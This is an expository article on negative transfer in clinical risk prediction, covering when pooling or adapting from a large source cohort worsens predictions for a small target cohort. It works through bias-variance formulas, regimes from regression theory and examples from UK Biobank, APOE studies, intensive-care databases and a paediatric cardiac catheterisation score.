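# Negative transfer from a large source cohort to a small target cohort, and how regularised adaptation limits it

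## What is negative transfer between cohorts?

Negative transfer occurs when a model for one group of people predicts less accurately because its makers used data, or a finished model, from another group. In *Structured Transfer Learning for Survival Risk Stratification in Data-Sparse Clinical Cohorts*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) wanted risk models for participants of Asian background in UK Biobank, a large British health database. Their sample included only 2,534 such participants, compared with 150,093 of White or other European background, which made it tempting to borrow from the larger group.

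The larger group is the source cohort and the smaller one is the target cohort. A target-only model uses just the 2,534 people in the target cohort, and with so few people and even fewer strokes, its estimates are noisy. Pooling fits one model to everybody, with no allowance for differences between the cohorts. Only about one person in sixty would come from the target cohort, so the pooled model would be close to a model of the source cohort. Direct transfer applies the source model unchanged, without using the target data. Adaptation starts from the source model and adjusts it using the target data. Pooling, direct transfer and adaptation all use information from the source cohort, and any of them can do harm.

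### Error, penalties and scores

Most of these models are regressions. A regression multiplies each predictor (such as age, blood pressure or smoking) by a number, its coefficient, and adds up the products to give a person's risk score. In a Cox model, the standard regression for the time until an event such as a stroke, a coefficient is the change in the logarithm of the event rate when the predictor rises by one unit.

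Imagine drawing a fresh sample of 2,534 people many times over and refitting the model each time. The estimates of a coefficient scatter, and the size of that scatter is their variance. The distance between their average and the true value is their bias. For squared error the two combine simply:

$$\text{expected squared error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

An unconstrained model fitted to a small target cohort has little bias but high variance. Fitting the model to a source cohort sixty times as large leaves hardly any variance, but the coefficients then describe the source population and may be biased for the target.

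High variance leads to overfitting. The coefficients come out too large, as Pavlou, Omar and Ambler (2024), in *Penalized Regression Methods With Modified Cross‐Validation and Bootstrap Tuning*, explain, so high predicted risks are too high and low ones too low. The usual remedy is a penalty on the size of the coefficients. Ridge regression picks the coefficients β that minimise

$$\text{misfit}(\beta)+\lambda\sum_j\beta_j^2$$

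and the lasso puts the absolute values |β| in place of the squares, which sets some coefficients to exactly zero and so drops those predictors. Both are forms of shrinkage: they pull noisy estimates toward zero, accepting some bias for a larger cut in variance. (Adaptation methods often pull toward the source cohort's estimates instead.) The number λ sets the strength of the pull. At zero the penalty vanishes, and at very large values everyone's predicted risk is nearly the same.

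An analyst needs held-out data, meaning data from people not used to fit the model, to choose λ, because the unpenalised model always fits the training data best. Cross-validation lets the analyst use a small dataset for both fitting and testing. The analyst splits it at random into, say, ten parts, fits the model on nine of them for a range of λ values, scores each fit on the tenth, and repeats until every part has been used for testing. The analyst then fits the model to all the data using the λ with the best total score.

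For outcomes that unfold over time, the usual score is the concordance index, or C-index, which is based on comparable pairs of people. If one person has a stroke in year three and another is still free of stroke in year eight, the pair is comparable because it is clear who had the event first. If the second person had left the study in year two, the pair would not be comparable. The common estimate, which *The C-index Multiverse* (2025) credits to Harrell and others in 1982, is the share of comparable pairs in which the person with the earlier event had the higher predicted risk. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The index depends only on the order of the predictions, so doubling every coefficient in a Cox model leaves it unchanged even though the predicted risks change substantially. Lillelund, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers heavily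 overuse the C-index, often where it does not match what they want the model to do.

### From a workshop paper to a formula

Zhang, Deng and colleagues date the first study of negative transfer to 2005 in *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (2020). In *To Transfer or Not To Transfer* (2005), a short workshop paper at the NIPS machine-learning conference, Rosenstein, Marx and colleagues tried to predict whether a person would accept a meeting invitation. They had between 99 and 400 examples from each of 21 people. They made one person the target, set aside 100 of that person's examples for testing, trained on between 2 and 32 of the rest, and used all the examples from one or more other people as the source.

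The study compared pooling, a target-only classifier, and an adapted classifier that kept separate parameters for the two sources of data but drew them together as far as the data allowed. The adapted classifier almost never did worse than pooling, but it did worse than the target-only classifier for many pairs of dissimilar people. A comparison with pooling alone would therefore have made adaptation look safe. Both the harm and the benefit of adaptation shrank as the number of examples from the target person grew.

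For the next decade or so the term kept a loose meaning, roughly that source data can hurt. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, gave it a formula. Let A be a learning algorithm, S the source data and T the target data, and let R be the expected loss of a fitted model on new people from the target population. The negative transfer gap is

$$\text{gap}=R\big(A(S,T)\big)-R\big(A(\varnothing,T)\big)$$

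where the second term is the same algorithm run with no source data. A positive gap means negative transfer. Estimating the gap takes people in the target cohort whose outcomes are known, and Zhang and colleagues point out that without them nobody can compute it.

Work on linear regression tends to subtract the other way round. Obst, Ghattas and colleagues (2021), in *Transfer Learning for Linear Regression*, and after them Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Petetin (2025), in *When to Transfer*, use a transfer gain:

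$$\text{gain}=R(\text{target-only model})-R(\text{borrowing model})$$

If the target-only model has an error of 10 and the borrowing model has an error of 12, the gap is 2 and the gain is −2. The gain is always minus the gap when both compare the same two models. The signs are easy to mix up. Cherkaoui and colleagues describe Wang's gap as negative when borrowing hurts, but Wang's own formula makes it positive. The gain is more convenient because it is negative when transfer is negative. For a score where higher is better, such as the C-index, the gain is instead the borrowing model's score minus the target-only model's.

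Both numbers are averages. Obst and colleagues first define the gain for one person, meaning one set of predictor values, averaged over the random noise in the training data. They show that in linear regression the gain can be positive for one person and negative for another in the same cohort. Predictions can therefore improve on average across a cohort while getting worse for some of its members.

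Wang and colleagues trace negative transfer to differences between the two populations in the joint distribution of predictors and outcome. *TransFusion* (2024), a paper on regression with many predictors, distinguishes two such differences. Under model shift, the coefficients differ, so the same rise in blood pressure might add more to the risk of stroke in one cohort than in the other. The vector of differences between target and source coefficients is called the contrast, and a source cohort is informative when the contrast is small. Under covariate shift, the distribution of the predictors differs. For example, the target cohort may be younger or more uniform. Wang and colleagues tested what amounts to covariate shift alone by distorting the source images in an image-recognition task while leaving their labels correct, and none of the three methods they tried showed negative transfer.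 This result comes from a single pair of image collections that were already known to be very similar.

### The choice of comparator

Covariate shift can make a model score worse in the target cohort than in the source cohort, and this is commonly mistaken for failed transfer. Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, simulated this with a yes-or-no outcome and a single predictor. The coefficient was 3 in both cohorts, but the predictor's standard deviation was 1 in the original cohort and 0.75 in the new one. The C-statistic, the C-index's counterpart for yes-or-no outcomes, fell from 0.92 to 0.88. A model refitted in the new cohort also scored 0.88, so borrowing the original model had not lowered the score. The people in the new cohort were more alike, which made them harder for any model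 to rank.

The same thing happens with real patients. Nieboer and colleagues used one trial to build a model of death within six months of a brain injury, then tested it on 14 other studies. The model scored 0.71 on the original trial. In one of the other studies, SLIN, its score dropped to 0.68, but a model refitted to SLIN's own patients also scored 0.68. In another, HIT I, its score rose to 0.72, but the local refit scored 0.79. The refits had an advantage because they were scored on the same patients used to fit them, so a target-only model would probably score below 0.79 on new HIT I patients. Still, the two cases show that comparing source and target performance can mislead in either direction.

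Another of their simulations shows harm that the C-statistic does not detect. The coefficient was 3 in the source cohort and 2 in the target cohort. With a single predictor, both values rank people identically, so the borrowed and refitted models had the same C-statistic, 0.92. But for someone with a predictor value of 0.5, a coefficient of 3 gives a risk of 82% when the true risk is 73%. The gain from borrowing is therefore zero when measured by ranking but negative when measured by the accuracy of the predicted risks, at least once the target cohort is large enough to estimate its own coefficient tolerably well.

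So the comparison has to be with a target-only model, in the target cohort, on a score that fits the purpose. The choice of target-only model can reverse the conclusion. Wang and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise office objects in photographs taken with an SLR camera, using product photographs from Amazon as the source data. With labels for a tenth of the target training photographs, the network got 78.6% right, 28.4 percentage points more than the same method without the Amazon photographs. With labels for half of them, it got 84.5% right, 4.6 points less than the target-only version. The second result is negative transfer because the extra labels improved the target-only version more than the network that also used the Amazon photographs.

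Wang and colleagues require that the same algorithm be compared with and without the source data, because the alternatives fail. One alternative is to compare a borrowing method with the best possible target-only algorithm. But nobody can compute that best, even with test data, and a poor algorithm that never used the source data would count as negative transfer merely for being poor. Another is to compare the best borrowing algorithm with the best target-only one. Negative transfer could then never occur, because the borrowing algorithms include one that discards the source data, so the best of them can never do worse. Negative transfer is therefore a fault of a particular method on particular data, not of the source cohort itself.

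This rule isolates the effect of the source data, which is useful for studying an algorithm. A clinic deciding whether to borrow data needs to know whether pooling beats the best model it could fit to the target cohort alone. Suppose an unpenalised regression has an error of 10 on the target cohort alone and 8 with the source cohort pooled in. Under Wang's rule, borrowing has reduced the error by 2. But if a well-tuned ridge regression on the target cohort alone has an error of 7, the clinic would have done better with that model than with the pooled regression. This second comparison is the one that matters for patients, although it attributes to transfer some losses that come from a weak choice of algorithm.

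Boharon and Dar (2026), in *Transfer Learning of Linear Regression with Multiple Pretrained Models*, use this stricter definition. They count a method as negative transfer when it has a higher test error than optimally tuned ridge regression on the target data, which they call an ideal baseline for linear regression. Optimally tuned ridge has the lowest expected error of any method that uses only the target data if the predictors are normally distributed, uncorrelated and equally variable, and the true coefficients are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and a common variance. Under those assumptions, the best target-only algorithm is known, although Wang and colleagues thought it out of reach. Clinical predictors seldom meet these assumptions. Weight and blood pressure, for example, rise together. Where only a handful of predictors matter, the lasso may do better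 than ridge, so a fair test of borrowing would compare it with both.

The penalty λ is also hard to tune optimally in a small cohort. Pavlou and colleagues argue that ten-fold cross-validation tends to choose a λ that is too large for the full dataset, because it fits each trial model on only 90% of the people and smaller samples need stronger penalties. Their remedy is to resample people with replacement into a dataset slightly bigger than the original, so that each training part is as large as the real cohort. *Penalization and shrinkage methods produced unreliable clinical prediction models* simulated 500 datasets at each sample size and found that the chosen λ varied more in smaller samples. *To tune or not to tune*, a study of ridge regression in small or sparse datasets, repeats the warning that shrinkage can work well on average and still fail to improve predictions in an analyst's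 particular dataset.

Borrowing from the source cohort looks good when it is compared with a target-only model whose penalty is badly chosen, and probably looks even better when that model has no penalty. For example, the headline comparison in Yu and colleagues is with an unpenalised Cox model, although they also ran penalised ones.

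## When does adding a large cohort make predictions for a small one worse?

Adding a large cohort makes predictions for a small one worse when the bias it introduces increases the error by more than the reduction in variance decreases it. This trade-off is easiest to see in a model with no predictors, which predicts the same estimated average, say of blood pressure, for every new person. Chen, Owen and Shi (2013) analyse this case in *Data enriched linear regression*. Their problem came from Google, which had a small panel of consumers selected by probability sampling and a potentially much larger panel of people who had opted in.

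### One average, two cohorts

Let the target cohort have n people and a true mean of θ, and let the source cohort have N people and a true mean of θ + d. Individual values vary around their own cohort's mean with variance s², the same in both. The target-only estimate is the average of the n target values. It has no bias, so its expected squared error is just its variance:

$$E_{\text{target}}=\frac{s^2}{n}$$

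Pooling averages all n + N values. The variance falls to s²/(n + N), but source people make up a share N/(n + N) of the data and pull the average toward their own mean by that share of d:

$$E_{\text{pool}}=\frac{s^2}{n+N}+\left(\frac{N}{n+N}\right)^2 d^2$$

The saving in variance is s²/n − s²/(n + N), which simplifies to s²N/(n(n + N)). Pooling does harm when the squared bias exceeds this saving. Multiplying both sides by (n + N)²/N² leaves a short condition:

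$$d^2>s^2\left(\frac1n+\frac1N\right)$$

The right-hand side is the variance of the difference between the two sample averages. Pooling is therefore harmful when the true difference between the cohorts exceeds one standard error of the observed difference, which is the typical size of its random error. Significance tests usually miss a true difference of about that size, so harm is hard to detect in a small cohort.

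Direct transfer uses the source average alone. Its error is d² + s²/N, so it does worse than the target average alone when d² exceeds s²(1/n − 1/N). When the source cohort is very large, this threshold is almost the same as the one for pooling, because the pooled average is then almost the source average.

With n = 100 and s = 1, the target-only error is 0.01. If the means differ by a fifth of a standard deviation (d = 0.2), adding 20 source observations lowers the error slightly, to 1/120 + (20/120)² × 0.04 = 0.0094. Pooling increases the error when 0.04 > 0.01 + 1/N, which holds for any N above 33. With 10,000 source observations, the pooled error is 0.0393, about 3.9 times the target-only error, and all but 0.0001 of it is due to bias.

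At d = 0.05, the same 10,000 observations cut the error about fourfold, to 0.0025. No source size can do harm here, because d² is 0.0025 and the right-hand side of the condition never falls below 1/n, which is 0.01. Once d² exceeds s²(1/n + 1), even a single source observation increases the error. With n = 100, a limited amount of source data helps and more does harm when d is between 0.1 and just over 1.

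Pooling can reduce the error by at most a factor of (n + N)/n, where n and N are the target and source sample sizes, but it can increase the error without limit. Chen and colleagues simulated 100 target and 1,000 source observations and compared pooling with several more cautious methods. Pooling did very well when the two means were close, but had the highest error of all the methods when they were far apart. Ignoring the source data can also increase error. Their regression simulations used 1,000 target observations and 10,000 noisier source observations. When the coefficients were the same in both, pooling came within 4% of the lowest error their method could reach with perfect tuning, while the target-only model had between 3.2 and 6 times that error.

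### The most a source cohort can be worth

Pooling weights each cohort by its headcount. In the example with 10,000 source observations, the target average gets a weight of 1%, whether d is 0.05 or 0.2. Suppose instead that the analyst can put any weight w on the target average and 1 − w on the source average. The error is then

$$E(w)=w^2\,\frac{s^2}{n}+(1-w)^2\left(\frac{s^2}{N}+d^2\right)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight:

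$$w^*=\frac{d^2+s^2/N}{d^2+s^2/N+s^2/n}$$

At this weight the error works out at w\* times s²/n. Since w\* is always below 1, the best weighting always beats the target-only estimate, however different the cohorts are. Its error equals that of a larger target cohort with no source at all. The size of that imaginary cohort is the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{w^*}=n+\frac{1}{1/N+d^2/s^2}$$

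As N grows, the second term rises toward a limit of s²/d². At d = 0.2, a source cohort of any size is worth at most 25 extra target observations. The first 100 source observations provide the equivalent of 20, and the next 9,900 add about five more. At d = 0.05, the limit is 400 target observations.

The table gives errors relative to the target-only estimate for n = 100 and s = 1.

| Source observations | Pooling, d = 0.05 | Pooling, d = 0.2 | Best weight, d = 0.2 |
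|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.56 | 1.50 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 3.40 | 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 3.93 | 0.80 |

With 10,000 source observations and d = 0.2, the best weight on the target average is 80%, not the 1% that pooling gives it.

Chen and colleagues stress that the bonus adds to n and does not multiply it. Twenty-five extra observations cut the error of a 100-person cohort by a fifth, but that of a 2,500-person cohort by only 1%, so borrowing mainly helps small cohorts. An analyst who has to choose the weight from data will gain less than the ceiling, because the best weight depends on d.

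A noisier source changes little. Chen and colleagues note that doubling the source variance has much the same effect as halving N, and halving a very large N has almost no effect. The limit comes from the difference d, which more source data does not reduce.

The same ceiling appears when the outcome is yes or no. Chen and Feng (2026), in *Reweighting for Transfer Classification*, study classifiers whose boundary between the two answers may point in a somewhat different direction in the source cohort. They call the size of this deviation the tilt, τ, and write s₊ for the strength of the source signal along the target's own direction. Up to constant factors, the lowest worst-case error that any method can achieve is

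$$\left[\,n+\frac{s_+^2}{1/N+\tau^2}\right]^{-1}$$

The second term is again an effective number of extra observations, and it levels off at s₊²/τ² as N grows. An infinite source cohort would determine the source boundary exactly, but several target boundaries would still be compatible with it, and choosing between them requires target data.

### Three regimes in regression

The algebra is more complicated for a regression model because it estimates many coefficients and its predictors vary at random from sample to sample. In *Precise High-Dimensional Asymptotics for Quantifying Heterogeneous Transfers*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derive the error of a pooled linear regression with p coefficients. They assume that both cohorts have the same noise variance σ² and that the target cohort has more people than there are coefficients. Their formulas become exact as p, n and N grow together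 in fixed proportions, and already closely match their simulations at p = 100.

The errors here are excess errors, meaning the part above the noise that no model can predict. For an unpenalised target-only regression the excess error is

$$E_{\text{target}}=\frac{\sigma^2p}{n-p}$$

Let Δ² be the squared contrast: the sum of the squared differences between the source and target coefficients when the predictors are uncorrelated and have variance 1. More generally, Δ² is the average squared gap between the predictions of the true source model and the true target model. A difference in the coefficient of a predictor that hardly varies therefore counts for little. When the predictors have the same distribution in both cohorts, the pooled model's excess error is

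$$E_{\text{pool}}=\frac{\sigma^2p}{n+N-p}+\Delta^2\left[\left(\frac{N}{n+N}\right)^2+\frac{p\,n\,N}{(n+N)^2(n+N-p)}\right]$$

The first term is variance and the rest is squared bias. The expression matches the one-average formula except for the last fraction, which comes from chance differences between the two samples' predictors.

Comparing the two errors gives three regimes. Yang and colleagues prove them for target cohorts with at least about three times as many people as coefficients:

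- If Δ² is at most σ²p/(n − p), a source of any size helps.
- If Δ² lies between σ²p/(n − p) and σ²n/(n − p), the source helps up to a certain size and does harm beyond it.
- If Δ² is at least σ²n/(n − p), no source size helps.

The lower threshold equals the target-only model's excess error. With unlimited source data, the pooled model becomes the true source model, whose excess error is Δ². Pooling then helps only if the true source model predicts better in the target cohort than the target-only model. In the one-average example, the corresponding limit is d² = s²/n.

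The limit is tight in practice. Dividing σ²p/(n − p) by p gives σ²/(n − p), which is roughly the squared standard error of a single target coefficient when the predictors are uncorrelated and have variance 1. A huge source cohort therefore helps only if its coefficients typically differ from the target's by less than that standard error. For a linear regression with 20 such predictors, a target cohort of 2,534 people and a noise standard deviation of 1, the typical difference must be less than 0.02. In a Cox model the standard errors depend more on the number of events than on the number of people, so the limit would be looser for a target cohort with few strokes.

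Cherkaoui and colleagues reach the same limit for pooled ridge regression with uncorrelated predictors. As the source cohort grows, the pooled model's error tends to the squared contrast, and the effect of source noise shrinks in proportion to 1/N. A moderate ridge penalty of fixed strength doesn't prevent this, because a large source cohort outweighs the penalty as well as the target data.

### How much source data is best?

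Yang and colleagues illustrate the regimes with p = 100 coefficients, n = 300 target observations and a noise standard deviation of 0.5. The target-only excess error is 0.25 × 100/200 = 0.125. They measure model shift by a parameter μ, with an expected squared contrast of 2μ². The thresholds are then μ = 0.25 (Δ² = 0.125) and μ = 0.433 (Δ² = 0.375).

Between the thresholds, the largest source that still helps is the positive solution N of a quadratic equation. It comes from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of Information Transfer from Heterogeneous Sources via Precise High-dimensional Asymptotics*, an earlier version of the same work:

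$$\big(\Delta^2(n-p)-\sigma^2p\big)N^2+\big(\Delta^2(n-p)^2-2\sigma^2pn\big)N+pn\big(\Delta^2(n-p)-\sigma^2n\big)=0$$

Solving it, and minimising the pooled error over N, gives these values:

| μ | Squared contrast | Best source size | Excess error at that size | Largest size that helps | Excess error with unlimited source data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.080 | about 720 | 0.069 | no limit | 0.080 |
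| 0.30 | 0.180 | about 200 | 0.102 | about 836 | 0.180 |
| 0.35 | 0.245 | about 120 | 0.114 | about 319 | 0.245 |
| 0.45 | 0.405 | 0 | 0.125 | none | 0.405 |

At μ = 0.3, the best pooled model uses 200 source observations, fewer than the target cohort has, and lowers the error by 18%. Pooling with unlimited source data would raise the error by 44%.

In the row for μ = 0.2, adding source data beyond a certain point raises the error, but any amount is still better than none. The error falls to 0.069 at around 720 source observations and then rises slowly toward 0.08, still far below 0.125. (The introduction of the 2025 paper lists μ = 0.2 among the shifts that eventually do harm, but according to its own formula and the 2021 version, any amount of source data helps at this shift.) Yang and colleagues also state that a finite best source size exists at every level of shift below the upper threshold,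 but their formula gives one only when Δ² is above σ²p/(2n), which here means μ above about 0.14. With smaller shifts, each additional source observation lowers the error.

*The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022) describes this pattern of falling and then rising error for models in general, not only linear regression, and explains it in the same way. When the target sample is too small to reach the lowest possible error, adding a few sufficiently similar outside samples reduces variance, but adding more increases bias by more than it reduces variance. The pattern can appear even with a large target sample if the problem is hard enough to need a larger one.

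One possible remedy is to add source data in steps and stop when performance in the target cohort drops. The 2021 paper tried this with neural networks in 15 case studies on text-classification datasets. Adding the data progressively took 65% less computation than standard training and gave the same accuracy, so the results support using the method to save computing time, but not to improve predictions.

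In theory, choosing the source size well can bring the worst-case error close to the lowest possible. Yang and colleagues prove a lower bound on this error for every method that is given only a limit on how far apart the two sets of coefficients may be. A crude rule, which pools the cohorts when the contrast is small and discards the source when it is large, comes within a constant factor of that bound as long as the cohorts' sizes are not too unequal. However, the rule requires knowing the contrast, and a factor of two or three in error matters to a clinic.

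All these thresholds compare pooling with an unpenalised regression on the target data alone, which makes pooling look better than a comparison with a tuned model would. If the squared target coefficients add up to 1, standard theory gives an excess error of about 0.106 for optimally tuned ridge regression on the 300 target observations, compared with 0.125 for the unpenalised regression. At μ = 0.35, pooling has an excess error of 0.114 even at the best source size. This is lower than the unpenalised regression's error but higher than ridge's, so by the stricter definition there is negative transfer at every source size.

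A pooled model can also include a penalty. Yang and colleagues simulated cohorts of 100 people each, with 50 coefficients to estimate, and fitted a pooled model with a ridge penalty and a separate weight for each cohort. It beat target-only ridge across the shifts they tried. Because this model can give the source cohort almost no weight, it should rarely do worse than target-only ridge when it is tuned well. However, their 2021 paper tuned it on a separate validation set as large as the training set, and few small cohorts have enough people for that.

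### When only the predictors differ

Yang and colleagues also study covariate shift alone, with no difference in the coefficients. Pooling then adds no bias and always beats the unpenalised target-only model, provided the relation is linear. If the relation is curved, the best straight-line fit depends on the distribution of the covariates, so covariate shift makes the two cohorts' best-fitting coefficients differ.

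Yang and colleagues compare sources that have the same predictor distribution as the target with sources that have a different one. To make the comparison fair, they consider shifts that increase the spread in some directions and reduce it by the same factors in others. Any such shift lowers the pooled error relative to a matched source when the source is smaller than the target, and raises it when the source is larger.

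A case with two uncorrelated predictors shows why. Let both have variance 1 in the target cohort, let the noise variance be 1, and let vⱼ be the variance of predictor j in the source. In large samples, the error contributed by coefficient j is about 1/(n + Nvⱼ), because a predictor that varies more reveals more about its coefficient. With n = 300 and no source, the two contributions add up to 0.0067. Now compare a matched source with one in which the first predictor's standard deviation is doubled and the second's halved, so that the variances are 4 and ¼:

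| Source observations | Matched source | Shifted source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0050 | 0.0045 |
| 1,000 | 0.0015 | 0.0021 |

A source with an extreme shift would determine the first coefficient almost completely and add almost nothing about the second, which halves the total error whatever the size of the source. A matched source multiplies both contributions to the error by n/(n + N), which reduces the total by more than half only if N is larger than n, and by exactly half if the cohorts are the same size.

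When the source cohort is much larger than the target, a mismatch in the predictors makes the source data less useful, although every error in the table is still below 0.0067, the error from using the target data alone. Yang and colleagues found the same reversal in simulations that added a small model shift (μ = 0.1).

If the relation between predictors and outcome also differs between the cohorts, their predictor distributions help determine which cohort's relation a pooled classifier follows at each set of predictor values. Chen and Feng describe the classifier's prediction as the result of local votes. Each cohort's vote is for the outcome more likely in that cohort at those values, and its strength is the density of the cohort's people there times the margin by which that outcome is more likely. Suppose the target's vote is 0.2 for "yes" and the source's is 0.3 for "no". If the source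 has a share u of the total weight, the combined vote is 0.2(1 − u) − 0.3u, or 0.2 − 0.5u. It changes to "no" once u passes 0.4. Plain pooling with a source sixty times as large as the target sets u at about 0.98, so the pooled classifier predicts "no" at those values.

Even a small source share can reverse correct predictions where source people are concentrated. With u at one third, the target has twice the source's weight. But if source people are three times as dense as target people at those predictor values, and their margin is equally strong in the opposite direction, the source has 1.5 times the target's influence on the prediction there. A single weight for the whole source can therefore keep the correct prediction for some people and reverse it for others.

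### More coefficients than people

The regimes above require more target observations than coefficients, but genetic and imaging data often have fewer observations than coefficients. *Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Kim, Kim and Park, 2025) gives an exact condition for that case, though for a method other than pooling.

When coefficients outnumber observations, infinitely many models fit the training data perfectly. The target-only model in the comparison is the minimum-norm interpolator, which is the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. The transfer method first computes this interpolator for the source data. Then, among all the models that fit the target data perfectly, it picks the one closest to the source model. The target data therefore determine the model along every direction in which the target sample varies,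 and the source model determines it along the remaining directions.

This reverses the usual trade. The target-only interpolator sets the coefficients to zero in the directions that it cannot see, which is a large bias. The source reduces that bias but brings its own noise. Let B² be the sum of the squared target coefficients and σ² the source noise variance. For uncorrelated normal predictors with variance 1, the transfer method has a lower expected error than the target-only interpolator exactly when

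$$\frac{B^2-\Delta^2}{\sigma^2}>\frac{p}{p-N-1}$$

The formula requires N + 1 < p. It follows that Δ² must be smaller than B²: the contrast has to be smaller than the target coefficients themselves. The best source size, when one exists, is

$$N^*=p-1-\sqrt{\frac{p(p-1)\,\sigma^2}{B^2-\Delta^2}}$$

Neither formula contains n, the size of the target cohort, so n affects how large the gain is, but not whether there is one or how much source data to use.

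For example, with 500 coefficients, 50 target observations, B² = 10, Δ² = 4 and a noise variance of 1, the error is 9.1 without the source cohort. Adding 295 source observations lowers it to 7.2, the minimum. With more than 415, the error is higher than it would be without the source.

Unlike the upper limit in pooled regression, this one comes from noise in the source model. Even when the source cohort is identical to the target (Δ² = 0), the formula gives a limit of 341 observations. An interpolator becomes extremely unstable as the number of observations approaches the number of coefficients, because it has to fit every random error with almost no freedom left. Boharon and Dar find the same effect in a related method, whose target error peaks when the source models have about as many coefficients as training observations. A penalty on the source model would presumably remove much of this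 instability. The result does not cover source cohorts with more people than coefficients, which include many large health databases.

The benefit of transfer again depends on the comparator. A minimum-norm interpolator is the limit of ridge regression as the penalty goes to zero, so it cannot beat optimally tuned ridge. In the example with 500 coefficients, the choice between them hardly matters, because tuned ridge also has an error of about 9.1. With 60 coefficients and everything else unchanged, the target-only interpolator has an error of 7.2, and transfer from the best source size, 35 observations, lowers it to 6.9. The condition for a gain holds, but tuned ridge on the same 50 target observations, with no source data, has an error of about 3.5.

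## Which differences between real cohorts do the damage?

Real cohorts usually differ in many ways, but only some of these differences make transfer harmful. A difference is harmful when it changes the relation between predictors and outcome, or when it allows a model to identify the cohort and base predictions on that instead of on medical signs.

### Case mix and baseline risk

Case mix, the spread of patient characteristics in a cohort, can considerably change a model's C-statistic. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* describes an analysis of a coronary risk model in which the C-statistic rose by about 0.05 for every five years added to the standard deviation of age. The paper also reports results from 364 general practices for QRISK2, a British cardiovascular risk score, which ranked patients less well in practices with older patients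 and more smokers. Those patients may be more alike, as in the simulation by Nieboer and colleagues, or the predictors may have different effects in high-risk populations. The paper leaves both explanations open, and only the second would be a reason not to borrow from the source cohort.

Baseline risk is how common the outcome is among people with the same predictor values. Suppose the source model gives someone a risk of 10%. If everybody's true odds in the target cohort are half what the model predicts, that person's risk is really 5.3%, and if they are double, it is 18.2%. Neither error changes the C-statistic. *Do population-level risk prediction models that use routinely collected health data* allowed baseline risk to vary between general practices in QRISK3, the successor to QRISK2. Overall discrimination and calibration hardly changed, but patients with a QRISK3 risk of 10% now had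 a much wider range of predicted risks, and a substantial number moved to a different treatment category. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* cites a review in which another coronary model overestimated risk by amounts that varied substantially between settings.

Wrong baseline risks matter to patients near a treatment threshold. They are also the easiest fault to correct, because the analyst has to estimate only one number, the model's intercept, from the target data.

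### Effects that differ

A difference between the cohorts' coefficients is harder to correct. One of the clearest measured examples is APOE, a gene whose ε4 variant raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. *APOE Genotype and Alzheimer Disease Risk Across Age, Sex, and Population Ancestry* estimated that people with one copy of ε4 and one of the common ε3 variant had an odds ratio of 4.54 among East Asian participants, 3.46 among White, 2.18 among Black and 1.90 among Hispanic participants.

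Regression works with the logarithms of these ratios, which are 1.24 for White and 0.78 for Black participants, a difference of 0.46. The confidence interval for the 7,145 Black participants implies a standard error of about 0.07. Borrowing from a very large source does harm once the difference exceeds the target's own standard error. The White coefficient would therefore be the better choice only in a Black cohort of about 160 people or fewer, given a similar mix of patients and controls. Some of the difference may come from how the studies recruited and diagnosed people. The East Asian figure, in particular, comes entirely from earlier publications.

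### Measurement and coding

Coefficients can also differ because hospitals record the same thing differently. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* (Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) compared intensive-care patients at a university hospital in Dresden with those in MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital. One of the 28 predictors, the percentage of oxygen in the air a patient breathes in, averaged 31% in Dresden and 55% in Boston.

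Models fitted to the Dresden data link a higher percentage of inspired oxygen to a higher risk of death, while models fitted to the Boston data link a lower percentage to a higher risk. The likely reason is that Dresden enters 21%, the share of oxygen in ordinary air, for patients who are not on a ventilator, so a low value there tends to mark someone well enough to breathe unaided. In Boston the value was missing for 46% of patients. A Dresden model that borrowed the Boston coefficient would have the wrong sign.

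Albumin, a blood protein, had similar distributions in the two hospitals, but its relation to mortality was also reversed. Boston's models linked high albumin to lower mortality, in line with the medical literature, while Dresden's linked it to higher mortality. Bohlen and colleagues suspect confounding specific to one dataset. Comparing the predictors' distributions would have flagged the oxygen variable but not albumin.

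The outcome may depend on the hospital. Boosted decision trees trained in Boston to predict a stay of at least seven days had an AUC of about 0.58 in Dresden, where the best local model reached 0.74. (AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is another name for the C-statistic.) *External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index* reports a similar failure for models that predict whether a child in hospital will need intensive care. Models from many institutions did much worse at a single hospital than models developed there with the same method and data elements. The paper names the outcome as the likely cause, because whether a child goes to intensive care depends partly on available beds, staffing and local protocols.

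### A registry score in a Paris hospital

Several of these differences can occur together, as in a study of children with heart defects. *Validating predictive models on EHRs data* (Quennelle, Malekzadeh-Milani and colleagues, 2026) tests the IMPACT score, which predicts complications of cardiac catheterisation. Its coefficients come from a US registry of 39,725 procedures at 74 centres. The target cohort was 2,980 patients at the Necker children's hospital in Paris, of whom 211 had complications. The US coefficients gave an AUC of 0.642 and a local refit gave 0.719, so the transfer gain was −0.077.

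Quennelle and colleagues fitted the local model to 70% of the patients and validated it on the remaining 30%. It is less clear whether they tested the US score on the same 30%, because the results section gives both figures for the validation cohort, while the methods section describes applying the US score to all patients. Thirty per cent of the cohort would include only about 63 patients with complications. An AUC near 0.7 then has a standard error of roughly 0.04, which makes the size of the gap uncertain. It is still plausible that the local model did predict better. It had only five predictors and was fitted to about 148 events, so its variance was already low and borrowing from the US data could not have reduced it much.

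The coefficients differed between the two cohorts. Having a single working heart ventricle multiplied the odds of a complication by 2.42 in Paris and 1.23 in the registry. Going from the lowest to the highest of six categories of procedure risk multiplies the odds by 12.8 in the registry model but only 2.9 in the Paris model, where each step has the same odds ratio of 1.24. Baseline risk cannot explain the gap in AUC, because the complication rate was 7.1% in both cohorts and a wrong intercept would leave the AUC unchanged anyway.

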